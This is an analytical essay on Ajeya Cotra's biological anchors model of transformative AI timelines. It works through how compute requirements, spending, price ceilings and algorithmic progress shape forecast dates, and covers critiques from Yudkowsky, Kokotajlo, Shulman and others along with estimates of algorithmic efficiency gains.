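Going from the short to the long horizon adds 5 to 7 OOM, about half of a 12 OOM gap. At 3.6-fold growth per year, that adds 9 to 13 years. Speeding growth up from 3.6-fold to 10.7-fold closes a 12 OOM gap about 10 years sooner, so the choice of horizon matters about as much as the growth rate, though faster growth also shortens the delay from a longer horizon. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* therefore understates the differences between horizons when it says they hardly register on a 12 OOM scale compared with algorithmic progress.

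The conversion also explains why very different compute estimates can give similar dates, which puzzled Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022). The raw estimates of the compute needed differ by 17 OOM, but when he ran the model with his own inputs, four of the six anchors gave dates between 2030 and 2070. Other forecasts were similar. The forecasting site Metaculus had a median of 2052, and a survey of 352 AI experts gave 2062 for AI that outperforms people at all tasks. Alexander wondered whether this agreement meant that the methods were converging on the truth.

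Because available compute grows exponentially, large differences in the compute required become much smaller differences in time. Even an anchor with a badly wrong requirement can give a date within a couple of decades of the others. All six anchors also use the same forecasts of prices and spending, so errors in those forecasts shift all six dates in the same direction.

### Why the late anchors are so late

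At a steady 0.42 OOM a year, the long-horizon date would be 2052 and the evolution date 2059. The ceilings delay them to 2062 and 2077.

For the evolution anchor, growth slows in three steps:

| Period | What is still growing | Growth (OOM per year) | Years per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 to 2042 | Spending, prices and algorithms at full rates | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| 2042 to 2058 | Prices and algorithms; spending only as fast as the economy | 0.28 | 3.5 |
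| 2058 to 2078 | Prices; spending only as fast as the economy | 0.13 | 7.5 |
| After 2078 | Spending only as fast as the economy | 0.013 | 78 |

The lifetime and short-horizon anchors reach their medians in the first period, when a tenfold error in the compute estimate moves the date by less than three years. The same error moves later dates much further. If evolution's computation were 10⁴² FLOP instead of 10⁴¹, the evolution anchor's date would move from 2077 to about 2148.

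The evolution date is also sensitive to the price ceiling, because the anchor's requirement is met only about a year before prices stop improving. Cotra's ceiling is 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar, 6.4 OOM above her figure for 2025. Rounding that gap to 6 OOM moves the evolution date from 2077 to 2101. A difference of less than half an order of magnitude in a price forecast for the 2070s therefore determines whether this anchor allows transformative AI before 2100.

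The ceilings are least convincing as absolute limits. According to Shah's summary, Cotra said progress would probably slow rather than stop, which is one reason she thought the model was too conservative about the distant future.

### Changing the weights and growth rates

Cotra's best guess gives the lifetime and short-horizon anchors a combined 25% of the weight, and her aggressive settings give them 50%. Making only this change in the approximation, and reducing the other weights in proportion, moves the median from 2049 to about 2042. Her full aggressive settings, which also change other inputs, move her own median from 2052 to 2040.

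Alexander changed most of the inputs at once. He gave 20% each to the lifetime, short-, medium- and long-horizon and evolution anchors, and dropped the genome anchor. He also made these changes:

- He lowered the spending limit from 1% of GDP to 0.1%, and economic growth from 3% to 2%.
- He assumed that the price of compute halves every 3.5 years instead of every 2.5.
- He had algorithms halve the requirement every 1.5 years, close to the rate that Hernandez and Brown measured for image classifiers.

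Alexander's changes moved the median from 2052 to about 2065. The long-horizon anchor had a 40% chance of success by 2100, and the evolution anchor would probably not succeed this century. In the approximation, his weights alone move the median three years earlier, and his other changes then move it about 15 years later. He concluded that all these changes "don't really do much", but they partly offset each other, and a small net change doesn't mean that the model is insensitive to each input.

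Shah's version also changed inputs in both directions. He ignored the genome anchor because he doubted that ordinary scaling laws would apply to such an unusual network. He gave 30% to the short horizon, 40% to the medium and only 10% to the long. He argued that even if a scientist produces one useful data point a year, that year's 2,000 working hours are only about 7 × 10⁶ seconds, close to the bottom of the long-horizon range.

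He also expected less spending, which pushed his estimate later. A $1 billion training run could imply a $10 billion project, about 40% of Google's annual research and development spending at the time. He also allowed for problems such as the difficulty of making models reliable, and for a possible public backlash. His median was about 2055.

Shah later made a rough estimate of how much compute a developer could save by training a model mostly on short-horizon data before giving it long-horizon tasks. For a task whose horizon was 7 orders of magnitude (OOM) longer, the saving was a little over 1 OOM, so he left his forecast nearly unchanged. In the approximation, saving 1 OOM would bring the long-horizon date forward by seven years, from 2062 to 2055, and the short-horizon date by less than three years.

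### Kokotajlo's median near 2030

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo called Cotra's report the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines and thought everyone should derive their forecasts from variations on it, but he disagreed with her numbers. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, he argued that the distribution of compute requirements should be substantially lower and might fall faster than she projected. He later recalled going through her spreadsheet, changing each input to what he thought was more accurate, and getting a median of about 2030.

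One of Kokotajlo's objections was that Cotra had removed probability from requirements companies could already afford, but not from high ones. He accepted that progress had been less dramatic than one would expect if AI were one OOM away, but said it had also been much more dramatic than one would expect if AI were 15 OOMs away. Cotra replied that she had reduced the probability of high requirements by giving the long-horizon and evolution anchors less weight than the short and medium horizons.

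He also suggested that a model with as many parameters as the brain has synapses, trained for the equivalent of 30 years, might already be transformative. Cotra thought this unlikely but not crazy, and said that anyone who believed it should give more weight to the lifetime anchor.

For the approximation to give a median of 2030 with unchanged growth rates, every requirement must fall by about 6.4 orders of magnitude, which is almost exactly the distance from the medium-horizon anchor to the lifetime anchor. A few years of faster algorithmic progress would reduce the shift needed but not eliminate it.

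Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that if the same method can produce 2030 or 2050, forecasters should admit that they start from intuition and then look for inputs to match it. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that intuition still plays a central role. Yudkowsky's objection has some force, because Cotra's own estimate of the requirement spans about 22 OOM, and lowering every value by 6.4 OOM stays well within the range she considered possible. The model can show what someone must assume to expect AI by 2030, but not whether those assumptions are correct.

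### Cotra's 2022 update

Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her median from 2050 to about 2040.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2036 | By 2050 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's personal view, 2020 | not stated | 15% | 50% | 2050 |
| Cotra's personal view, 2022 | 15% | 35% | 60% | about 2040 |

Her main reasons were that she now had a lower bar for what counts as transformative, that training on short horizons looked more likely to be enough, and that AI had improved faster than she expected. She also gave reasons to expect later dates, including possible regulation and the enormous investment required.

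The first two reasons lower the compute requirement. In the approximation, moving the median ten years earlier takes a shift of about 3 OOM. Her tenfold correction to the price of compute accounts for 1 OOM, leaving about 2. The medium- and short-horizon anchors are 3.5 OOM apart, so a partial move towards short horizons would cover the rest. Hadshar notes that Cotra had also become less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion on a training run by 2025, a change in the other direction.

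The update more than doubled her probability for 2036 but raised her probability for 2050 by only a fifth. None of her main reasons for it was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress, the input that later proved least accurate.

### The superforecasters' inputs

The superforecasters' slower growth rates make the anchors matter more. Once algorithms reach their ceilings, compute grows by only 0.11 OOM a year under the superforecasters' price and spending forecasts, so each OOM takes about nine years. Hadshar tried their median inputs as well as the most aggressive and most conservative ones, which roughly mark a 90% confidence interval for the median.

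| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Superforecasters, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

Even the most aggressive inputs give lower probabilities than Cotra's, but some of the inputs were soon out of date. The superforecasters' median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and developers had spent more than that by 2023. Cotra's $1 billion for 2025 was still more than ten times the highest estimate at that point, so it was not yet clear which forecast would be closer.

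With the superforecasters' median inputs, the model gives about a 35% chance that the compute is affordable by 2070. But when the organizers asked them directly at the end of the tournament, their median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%.

The survey counted AI as transformative if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a year, while Cotra's definition implies growth of about 30%, so a stricter definition in the survey can't explain the gap. Part of the gap may reflect the time between being able to afford the compute and building the model. But a ninefold gap suggests that most superforecasters rejected something more basic, such as Cotra's compute requirements or the idea that enough compute would lead to transformative AI. Hadshar thinks they probably would not have accepted the model's assumptions.

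Their direct answers also have problems. They gave a 13% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070, under a definition that included any economic transformation as profound as the one cheap substitutes for human labor would cause, but their median chance of growth above 15% by then was 3.75%. Their median for the same growth by 2100 was lower, at 3%, which is impossible for a single consistent forecaster. The 3.75% is good evidence that they were sceptical, but not a precise forecast.

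### Do the high and low anchors cancel out?

According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so removing every anchor except the medium horizon barely changes the model's estimates. This is right for the median, because Cotra's anchors and weights are balanced around the medium horizon. The lifetime anchor is 6.5 OOM below it and the evolution anchor is 6.5 OOM above it. The short horizon is 3.5 OOM below it and the long horizon is 3.5 OOM above it. The three anchors below the medium horizon have 35% of the weight, and the two above it, together with the chance that none is enough, also have 35%.

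The early probabilities don't cancel in the same way. The next table keeps the 10% chance that no anchor is enough and gives the other 90% to the medium horizon.

| Approximation | 10% date | By 2030 | By 2036 | By 2050 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All anchors | 2031 | 8% | 19% | 52% | 2049 |
| Medium horizon only | 2035 | 2.5% | 13% | 55% | 2047 |

Dropping the other anchors moves the median by only two years but cuts the chance of success by 2030 by more than two thirds. The lifetime and short-horizon anchors have a quarter of the weight but supply more than four fifths of the probability of success by 2030. The high anchors can't offset this, because they contribute almost nothing that early. The low anchors mattered much more to Open Philanthropy's question about the chance of transformative AI by 2036 than their effect on the median suggests.

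David Roodman, who reviewed the report, questioned combining the anchors at all. As quoted in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, he preferred a single model with two levels of training. The inner level trains one network, much as an animal learns during its life. The outer level searches for a good design, as evolution and AI researchers do. On this view, lifetime learning and evolutionary search are parts of one process rather than competing estimates of the total.

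The post replies that each of Cotra's weights is the probability that the first achievable transformative AI will take a particular form. Combining the anchors is therefore legitimate, but this also limits what a forecaster can learn from the cancellation, because if the lifetime anchor is right, the evolution anchor does not delay the date.

Cotra's probabilities for early dates were probably also too low because she included uncertainty about the compute requirement but used a single growth rate for prices and a single one for each anchor's algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, argued that this made the model overconfident. In a reply under *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra agreed that it should include wide uncertainty about algorithmic progress. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year from 2025, and every ceiling stays in place,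 the approximation's chance for 2030 rises from 8% to 15%. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that the original model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast in early 2026.

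## The dispute over what a lifetime, or any brain figure, says about AI

Much of the disagreement about early dates concerns the lifetime anchor, which Cotra gave 5% of the weight. In 2021 and 2022, some of her readers argued that she should have taken it much more seriously. Yudkowsky argued that no figure from biology could be used to predict when AI will arrive.

### The case for the lifetime anchor

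If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, a child's brain reaches general intelligence on about 10²⁴ FLOP. Some learning method can therefore reach it with that much computation and with ordinary experience, conversation and books as data.

The genome holds only about 6 × 10⁹ bits, one for every 50,000 connections in the brain, so it can't specify much of what an adult knows. This weakens the usual objection that much of the learning happened earlier, through evolution. The human brain also looks like an enlarged primate brain. Its main parts exist in other mammals, and few genetic changes separate early humans from their ape-like ancestors, so a major new design seems unlikely. On this view, people are more intelligent than other primates mostly because they have larger brains, longer childhoods and language, which lets each generation learn what earlier ones discovered.

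Supporters also compare animal brains with trained networks by the total compute each uses to learn. These estimates date from 2022, and many could be wrong by a factor of ten.

| Brain or network | Compute used in learning (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Roundworm brain | 10¹¹ |
| DQN (Atari games) | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Honeybee brain | 10¹⁷ |
| AlexNet (image classification) | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Lizard brain | 10¹⁹ |
| CLIP (images and captions) | 10²¹ |
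| Monkey visual cortex | 10²¹ |
| Cat brain | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Raven brain | 2 × 10²² |
| VPT (Minecraft) | 5 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ |
| Language areas of the human brain | 10²⁴ |
| Human brain | 10²⁵ |

In both groups, more compute tends to go with wider abilities. Extending the trend in training compute gave a forecast that AI would become about as capable as a raven between 2016 and 2024, and as a person between 2026 and 2032.

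The comparison is most convincing for vision. CLIP used about as much compute as a monkey's visual cortex and matches people on many image classification tasks. Cotra's neural network formula fits this case badly. It implies that a vision system running on 10¹³ FLOP per subjective second, a hundredth of her central brain estimate, would have about 3 × 10¹¹ parameters and take about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, even with a horizon of one second. That is more than 10,000 times what CLIP used, partly because CLIP is a much smaller network and does only part of the visual cortex's work. The formula may still be right for networks of the size Cotra had in mind, but developers may not need networks that large.

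Ranking AI systems against whole animals is largely a matter of opinion. VPT, which learned Minecraft mainly by imitating recordings of human players, can make diamond tools in the game, and a cat could not. But Minecraft is far less varied than a cat's environment, and VPT may have memorized common strategies rather than learned to plan.

Compute produces intelligence only when a suitable learning method uses it. The computers behind the cryptocurrency Ethereum, for example, had performed about 5 × 10²⁸ operations by 2022 and learned nothing. Comparing AI with brains by compute therefore assumes that machine learning methods are roughly as good as the brain's, which is the point in dispute.

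### What the lifetime figure leaves out

The 10²⁴ FLOP covers a child's learning but not the work evolution did to find the brain's learning method and its state at birth. The genome's small size doesn't show how much that work matters, because finding even a short set of instructions can take an enormous search.

Cotra's evidence that machines learn less efficiently than people included GPT-3, which was trained on about 100 lifetimes of text. But GPT-3 did far less computation on each word than a brain does, so its training used only about a third of the compute of one lifetime. It was much less efficient than a person in its use of data, but not obviously in its use of compute. Larger language models generally need less data to reach a given level of performance, so GPT-3 doesn't show that a brain-sized network would need 100 lifetimes of text.

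Karnofsky gave a stronger argument against the anchor. He didn't expect a network that starts in a random state to learn as efficiently as a child. Developers would first have to train it extensively to make it a good learner. On this view, a large training run replaces both evolution and childhood learning, and the lifetime figure counts only the childhood learning. Language models fit this account fairly well, since after very long training they can often pick up a new task from a few examples.

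### Byrnes and brain-like learning

The best current support for a low requirement comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes how he divides the brain into two subsystems. A learning subsystem starts out rather like an untrained neural network and learns from experience during the animal's life. A steering subsystem guides that learning, for example by making some outcomes rewarding and others unpleasant.

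If this is right, evolution supplied a learning algorithm and a set of drives, and the lifetime figure covers the computation the brain uses to acquire most of its knowledge. Byrnes, in *Challenges for Safe and Beneficial Brain Like AGI*, expects that researchers will eventually run such algorithms on computer chips. He thinks the result would be less like today's AI and more like a new intelligent species. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he argues that current language models are not AGI, and that they have large gaps in planning and carrying out long projects without help that their benchmark scores don't reflect.

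At Cotra's revised price for 2025, 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $260,000. Across Carlsmith's range of estimates for the brain, the cost runs from $2,600 to $26 million. Many companies and universities could pay this, so if Byrnes is right, human-level AI depends on finding an algorithm rather than on getting more compute. His account therefore supports a low eventual compute requirement but no particular date. Someone could find the algorithm next year or in 30 years, and trends in compute would be little help in predicting when.

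Much depends on how complicated the steering subsystem is. Asterisk's article also describes a 2016 proposal that evolution built many specific cost functions, or measures of error, to train different parts of the cortex in what the animal needs to learn. If a child relies on hundreds of these, researchers would have to rediscover them as well as copy the cortex's learning algorithm, and searching for the cost functions could take far more compute than a brain uses in one lifetime.

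Byrnes's view of language models has also become harder to defend. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, by early 2026 AI systems had progressed from tasks that take people seconds to tasks that take hours, and were close to handling tasks that take a full day. They did this without a brain-like algorithm, although many human projects take much longer than a day.

### Which anchors real training runs have passed

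Google's PaLM passed the raw lifetime figure of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022. In mid-2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 lifetimes. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, guesses 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a more recent model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5.

Neither number is certain to be the maximum, because Epoch AI's data cover only publicly announced models whose compute it can estimate. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. These estimates are useful for counting large models, but they can't be used as evidence of how much compute a given ability requires.

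Most of Cotra's anchors assume 2020 algorithms, so a fair comparison has to account for later improvements. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 would be equivalent to about 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

| Figure | FLOP | Passed in physical compute? | Passed after adjusting for algorithms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw lifetime figure | 10²⁴ | Yes, in 2022 | Not applicable (assumes brain-like learning) |
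| Lifetime anchor, Cotra's first median | 10²⁷ | Only if the 2026 guess is right | Yes |
| Lifetime anchor, final median | 10²⁸ | No | Yes |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | No | No, short by a factor of 10 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | No | No, by a factor of 3,000 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | No | No, by a factor of 30,000 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | No | No, by a factor of 10⁸ |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | No | No, by a factor of 10¹¹ |

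The raw lifetime figure has failed as a forecast for existing methods. Developers have exceeded it by a factor of several hundred, and the world economy is nowhere near the tenfold faster growth that Cotra's definition of transformative AI requires. The figure could still be right for a method that learns as efficiently as a brain.

The evidence against Cotra's own lifetime anchor is much weaker. She gave it a very wide distribution, so nearly half of the probability still lies above a training run that has just passed the median. Using the same bell curves as the earlier approximation of her dates, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP has about a three-quarters chance of being enough under the lifetime anchor, a little over a third under the short-horizon anchor, and only 15% under all the anchors combined. Economic growth also takes time to respond to a new technology, so a sufficient model could already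 exist without a visible effect on growth.

Physical compute could reach the lifetime anchor's final median within a few years. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimates that one site could perform more than 20 such runs each month, and expects a Microsoft site to perform more than 225 a month by the end of 2027. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the Microsoft site could perform 10²⁸ FLOP in a little over two months. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* projects a training run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028.

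Developers may choose not to do the largest training run they could. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that 44% of OpenAI's compute went to running models for users, and research experiments need much of the rest. Cotra's model estimates what a developer could afford, so it can be right about the available compute even if nobody does a run that large.

### Yudkowsky's case against every anchor

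*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) rejects the whole approach. Yudkowsky wrote the essay as an imaginary debate with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others, so most of their lines are his guesses at what they would say. He argues that the date of AI depends on how much computing power exists, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power AI needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate computing power, but they have no good graph of knowledge and hardly any idea how it affects how much computing power AI needs.

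Yudkowsky disputes that a brain estimate fills any of this gap. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy too differently for the comparison to mean anything. He argues that they use computation just as differently. The energy comparison looks absurd and the computation comparison doesn't, he says, because people know how brains and chips use energy but not how brains and future AI systems use computation.

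In a reply that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Karnofsky said he would take an energy-based forecast seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power, if it had shown insect-like abilities at about an insect's level of power, and if no better measure were available. He thinks computation roughly meets these conditions.

Karnofsky is right that computation is a better measure than power use. Larger training runs have produced better models for years, whereas a wasteful chip uses more power without improving the results. But even if compute reliably predicts ability in AI, forecasters still need a way to convert between brain and machine computation to estimate how much compute it takes to match a brain. The evidence for any such conversion is no better than comparisons like the one between CLIP and a monkey's visual cortex. Yudkowsky's analogy is a good reason to be very uncertain about the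 anchors, but not to ignore them.

He was confident that a human-level mind could run on less computation than a brain uses. Even a fast neuron typically fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain can take only about 100 steps in sequence when it recognizes something and must do the rest in parallel. A fast computer can do parallel work one step at a time, but work designed to run in sequence often can't be done in parallel. Some tasks should therefore take much less computation on a computer.

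Yudkowsky also wrote that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. Some readers disputed this and argued that the brain is close to the practical limits for ordinary computing hardware. Even if Yudkowsky's figure is correct, it concerns energy per operation and doesn't show that the brain performs unnecessary operations. His argument about sequential steps is better, but it shows only that designs needing less computation exist. Karnofsky said he wouldn't bet on AI software more than 100 times as efficient as the brain in the coming decades.

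### A method nobody foresaw

Yudkowsky's other main argument is that developers will probably reach human-level AI by a route that forecasters don't know about. When Moravec wrote *Mind Children*, a programmer typically wrote a chess program and ran it. Moravec could not have known that AI developers would later use millions or billions of times as much compute to train a system as to run it once.

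As late as 2007, researchers had no standard way to turn much more compute into better results. That year's winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged the results of 107 models. A developer today would probably train one large network instead.

Cotra's model does include algorithmic progress, but Yudkowsky thought a steady halving time couldn't represent changes of this kind. By his calculation, her rates imply that someone using 2006 methods could have matched AlphaGo with only 8 to 16 times as much compute. In the discussion of his essay, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy raised a similar problem, asking whether chatbots like ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, could compete with GPT-3 at any scale. Hernandez and Brown had similarly warned that efficiency ratios lose their meaning over long spans.

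Mark Xu replied that more compute improves each algorithm within a certain range, beyond which the gains fade. In his model, old and new algorithms perform fairly similarly when compute is scarce, and the new one's main advantage is that it keeps improving at scales where the old one has stopped. If researchers find such algorithms soon after the necessary compute becomes available, progress can stay smooth even though the methods change completely. Kosoy found it suspicious that one smooth relationship would hold across very different algorithms, and Xu's model doesn't explain why it should.

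Paul Christiano drew evidence from chess by comparing Fritz, the program that won the 1995 world computer chess championship, with Stockfish 8, a modern program. Modern algorithms would have cut the spending on compute needed to win that championship to about a fiftieth. Modern hardware would have cut it by far more than a factor of 1,000. But software looks much more important for reaching the 2015 standard of play, because the old program can't realistically scale up that far.

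The measured rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends heavily on the target level of ability. Transformative AI was far beyond anything 2020 methods had achieved, so Cotra was using a single halving time where it is least reliable. Yudkowsky was right about that weakness. But the chess result suggests her rates were too slow for such a demanding target, and a forecaster can correct that error without abandoning the method.

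### A soft upper bound

Karnofsky mainly replied that Yudkowsky had misread the purpose of the calculation. Cotra's report describes one expensive route to transformative AI and estimates when a developer could afford it. If someone finds a cheaper, unforeseen route before then, transformative AI would arrive sooner, so the calculation gives a soft upper bound on the date.

Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply, and answered that the compute-heavy route might not work at all. He suspected that if developers scaled up GPT-3's exact design to the size of a brain, it would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Developers have since gone well beyond GPT-4 by scaling up and refining broadly similar networks. Their designs differ from GPT-3's, so they don't test his exact claim, but their success makes the compute-heavy route much more plausible.

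In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the imaginary Open Philanthropy asks how he can deny that the forecast is an upper bound and still say that it is predictably too late. He admits that there is "some justice" in this and separates his view of the biological method, which he thinks reveals very little about dates, from his expectation that AI will arrive earlier than Cotra expects. His attack on the method is therefore no longer an argument for early AI. The history he cites doesn't favor early dates either, because the shift to large-scale training made AI require more computation than Moravec had assumed.

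Karnofsky's defense is also limited because Cotra expected the reasons for earlier and later dates to roughly cancel out, so she did not present her median of 2050 as an upper bound. Karnofsky's own median was about 2060. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* argues that Cotra's distribution should be wider and later, which would leave people little more certain about AI timelines than many were before 2020.

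An upper bound can be informative even when it is very high. Suppose that repeating evolution would take 20 OOM more compute than developers have, and that a forecaster spreads the probability of success evenly up to that point. Each OOM then gets 5%. If evolution were 40 OOM away, each would get 2.5%, so the evolution estimate affects the forecast chance of success in the next few OOM. Critics replied that using 10 OOM less compute usually requires an entirely different algorithm, whose compute requirements have little to do with those of the slower one. This is a good objection to spreading the probability evenly, but the bound still holds if repeating evolution would work and the estimate includes a suitable environment.

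Yudkowsky offered a compromise for people who insisted on using biology. They could treat evolution's computation as a high anchor and a single brain's computation as a low one, and expect the requirement to fall from the first towards the second as researchers learn more. By his count, the invention of modern training methods had already lowered it by 10 OOM. He didn't recommend using this to predict a date, but it closely resembles Cotra's model, in which algorithmic progress lowers a requirement that starts far above one lifetime. They still disagree, largely about how fast and how smoothly the requirement falls.

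Karnofsky thought a stronger objection than most of Yudkowsky's was that developers might run out of suitable training data before they run out of compute, in which case being able to afford the compute would not be enough. Supporters of early dates replied that money can buy data. A company with a $10 billion training run could spend another $1 billion to employ 2,000 professionals for five years, at $100,000 a year each, to build training environments and collect examples. This seems reasonable for skills that experts can demonstrate and check, but less so for projects whose success takes years to judge. Ordinary text may also run short. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* projects that a 2028 model will have 4.5 times less data than it could use.

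### Shulman's defense of Moravec

Carl Shulman thought Yudkowsky's dialogue treated Moravec unfairly. In it, Moravec predicts human-level AI for 2010, but the real Moravec gave that date for a sufficiently fast supercomputer. Shulman understood him to mean that human-level AI would come in the 2020s, once such hardware was cheap enough for researchers to use freely. Shulman thought Moravec's method looked good by that standard for such a difficult problem, even though computing prices had fallen more slowly than Moravec expected.

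Shulman argued more broadly that forecasters should pay most attention to computing power, because it had grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of people working on AI had grown by only a few. Researchers also need compute to test ideas, so some progress in software depends on progress in hardware. He therefore concluded that an unusually large share of the probability belonged in the next decade or so, while developers were rapidly increasing their spending. After that, he expected compute to grow more slowly and the chance of success in each year to fall.

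Kosoy pointed out that discoveries accumulate even if the number of researchers stays constant, so slow growth in the workforce doesn't imply slow growth in knowledge. Shulman answered that experiments running old and new software on old and new hardware also showed hardware contributing more. The growth rates in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* point to a nearly even split. Shulman was right that compute is essential to the forecast, but these figures don't justify giving algorithms much less attention.

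Moravec's record only partly supports Shulman. Cheap computing made large-scale training possible roughly when Moravec expected cheap brain-scale hardware. But his calculation left out training compute, so an accurate date would not show that matching the brain's speed is the right test.

Yudkowsky also cited Platt's law, a half-joking rule that forecasters always put AI 30 years away. Cotra's forecast of 2050, made in 2020, fits it exactly. Matthew Barnett tested the rule on a collection of past forecasts and found that the trend line put AI more than 30 years away. When he removed predictions for dates after 2100, which he admitted was arbitrary, the typical forecast was 25 years away. The rule is a fair warning that forecasters may adjust uncertain inputs until the answer sounds reasonable. But it doesn't show that any of Cotra's inputs is wrong, and if AI is ever built, a forecast of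 "a few decades" will have been correct at some point.

### Continued growth in hardware

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* also reports a narrower criticism from the blogger nostalgebraist, who argued that Cotra's model was just an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law continues. Moore's law is the long-running trend towards more transistors on each chip, and people often use the name for the falling price of computing in general. If that trend lasts long enough, developers can eventually afford enough computing to meet almost any requirement, even rerunning evolution. The retrospective replies that every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor hits the Earth, and that the model is still useful because it calculates a date.

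The comparison with a meteor understates the problem, because Cotra's date depends directly on how fast computing gets cheaper. On Cotra's own inputs, nostalgebraist was right. In the constant-growth approximation, the medium-horizon anchor gives a date of about 2044. If the price of compute stopped falling in 2025, spending and algorithms would reach their ceilings more than 2 OOM short, and economic growth alone would not close the gap until after 2200.

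He was not right, however, if algorithmic progress is faster. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year from 2025, with no ceiling, cheaper computing brings the medium-horizon date forward by only about two years, from about 2038 to about 2036. According to the retrospective, nostalgebraist had also questioned, almost as an aside, how far to trust Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress.

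## Measurements of algorithmic progress, from image classifiers to frontier models

Algorithmic progress is difficult to measure because developers change their algorithms, data and the size of their training runs at the same time, and researchers have to separate the effects. Estimates for language models range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year, partly because studies measure different things and call them all algorithmic progress.

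### From six fields to language models

Katja Grace's survey *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) covered logic problems, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, optimization and machine learning. She found that in many of these areas, the gains from better algorithms had been 50 to 100% as large as the gains from better hardware. But each field has its own measure of performance, and little of her evidence came from neural networks.

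Hernandez and Brown made a cleaner measurement in 2020 by training newer networks only until they matched the accuracy of AlexNet, a network that won an image recognition contest in 2012. By 2019 the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which means the compute required halved about every 16 months, the rate Cotra started from. The result is easy to interpret because the task and the target stayed the same, but it covers only one task, at a level of performance that developers could already reach in 2012.

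In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, mostly at Epoch AI, fitted a statistical model to the published results of hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. The statistical model uses a language model's number of parameters, amount of training data and date to estimate how well the language model predicts text. Any improvement explained by the date, after allowing for size and data, counts as algorithmic progress. On this measure, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, close to a threefold gain each year. The total gain was about 22,000-fold.

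Most later forecasts use this estimate, but it is very uncertain. Ho's own review for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year. The statistical model also assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. If the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, the model can't separate the effect of compute from the effect of better methods. Parker Whitfill argued that this could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high, a criticism that Ho called potentially devastating. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a much narrower range of 2 to 6 times a year, citing a 2024 study.

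### Estimates from benchmarks and task length

Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, are hard to use over long periods because new models soon score close to 100% on them. To solve this problem, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They gave each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, choosing the values that best fit 1,324 results from 179 models. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

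To separate compute from algorithms, they assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the effect of compute, and b is the quality of a model's algorithms and data. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained the models within each family by the same methods at different sizes. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of

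e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate depends heavily on k. The first two Llama families give 5× and 4× a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 20×. The full range is 1× to 50×. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to leave it out. When they tracked the models with the highest b instead of the most capable ones, the estimate rose to 9× a year.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates algorithmic progress from task length instead of benchmark scores. The evaluation group METR defines a model's time horizon as how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, ten times as much training compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as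 long. At that rate, compute would have had to grow about 14-fold a year to explain the trend alone. It grew about fourfold a year, which leaves a factor of about 3.5 a year for algorithmic progress.

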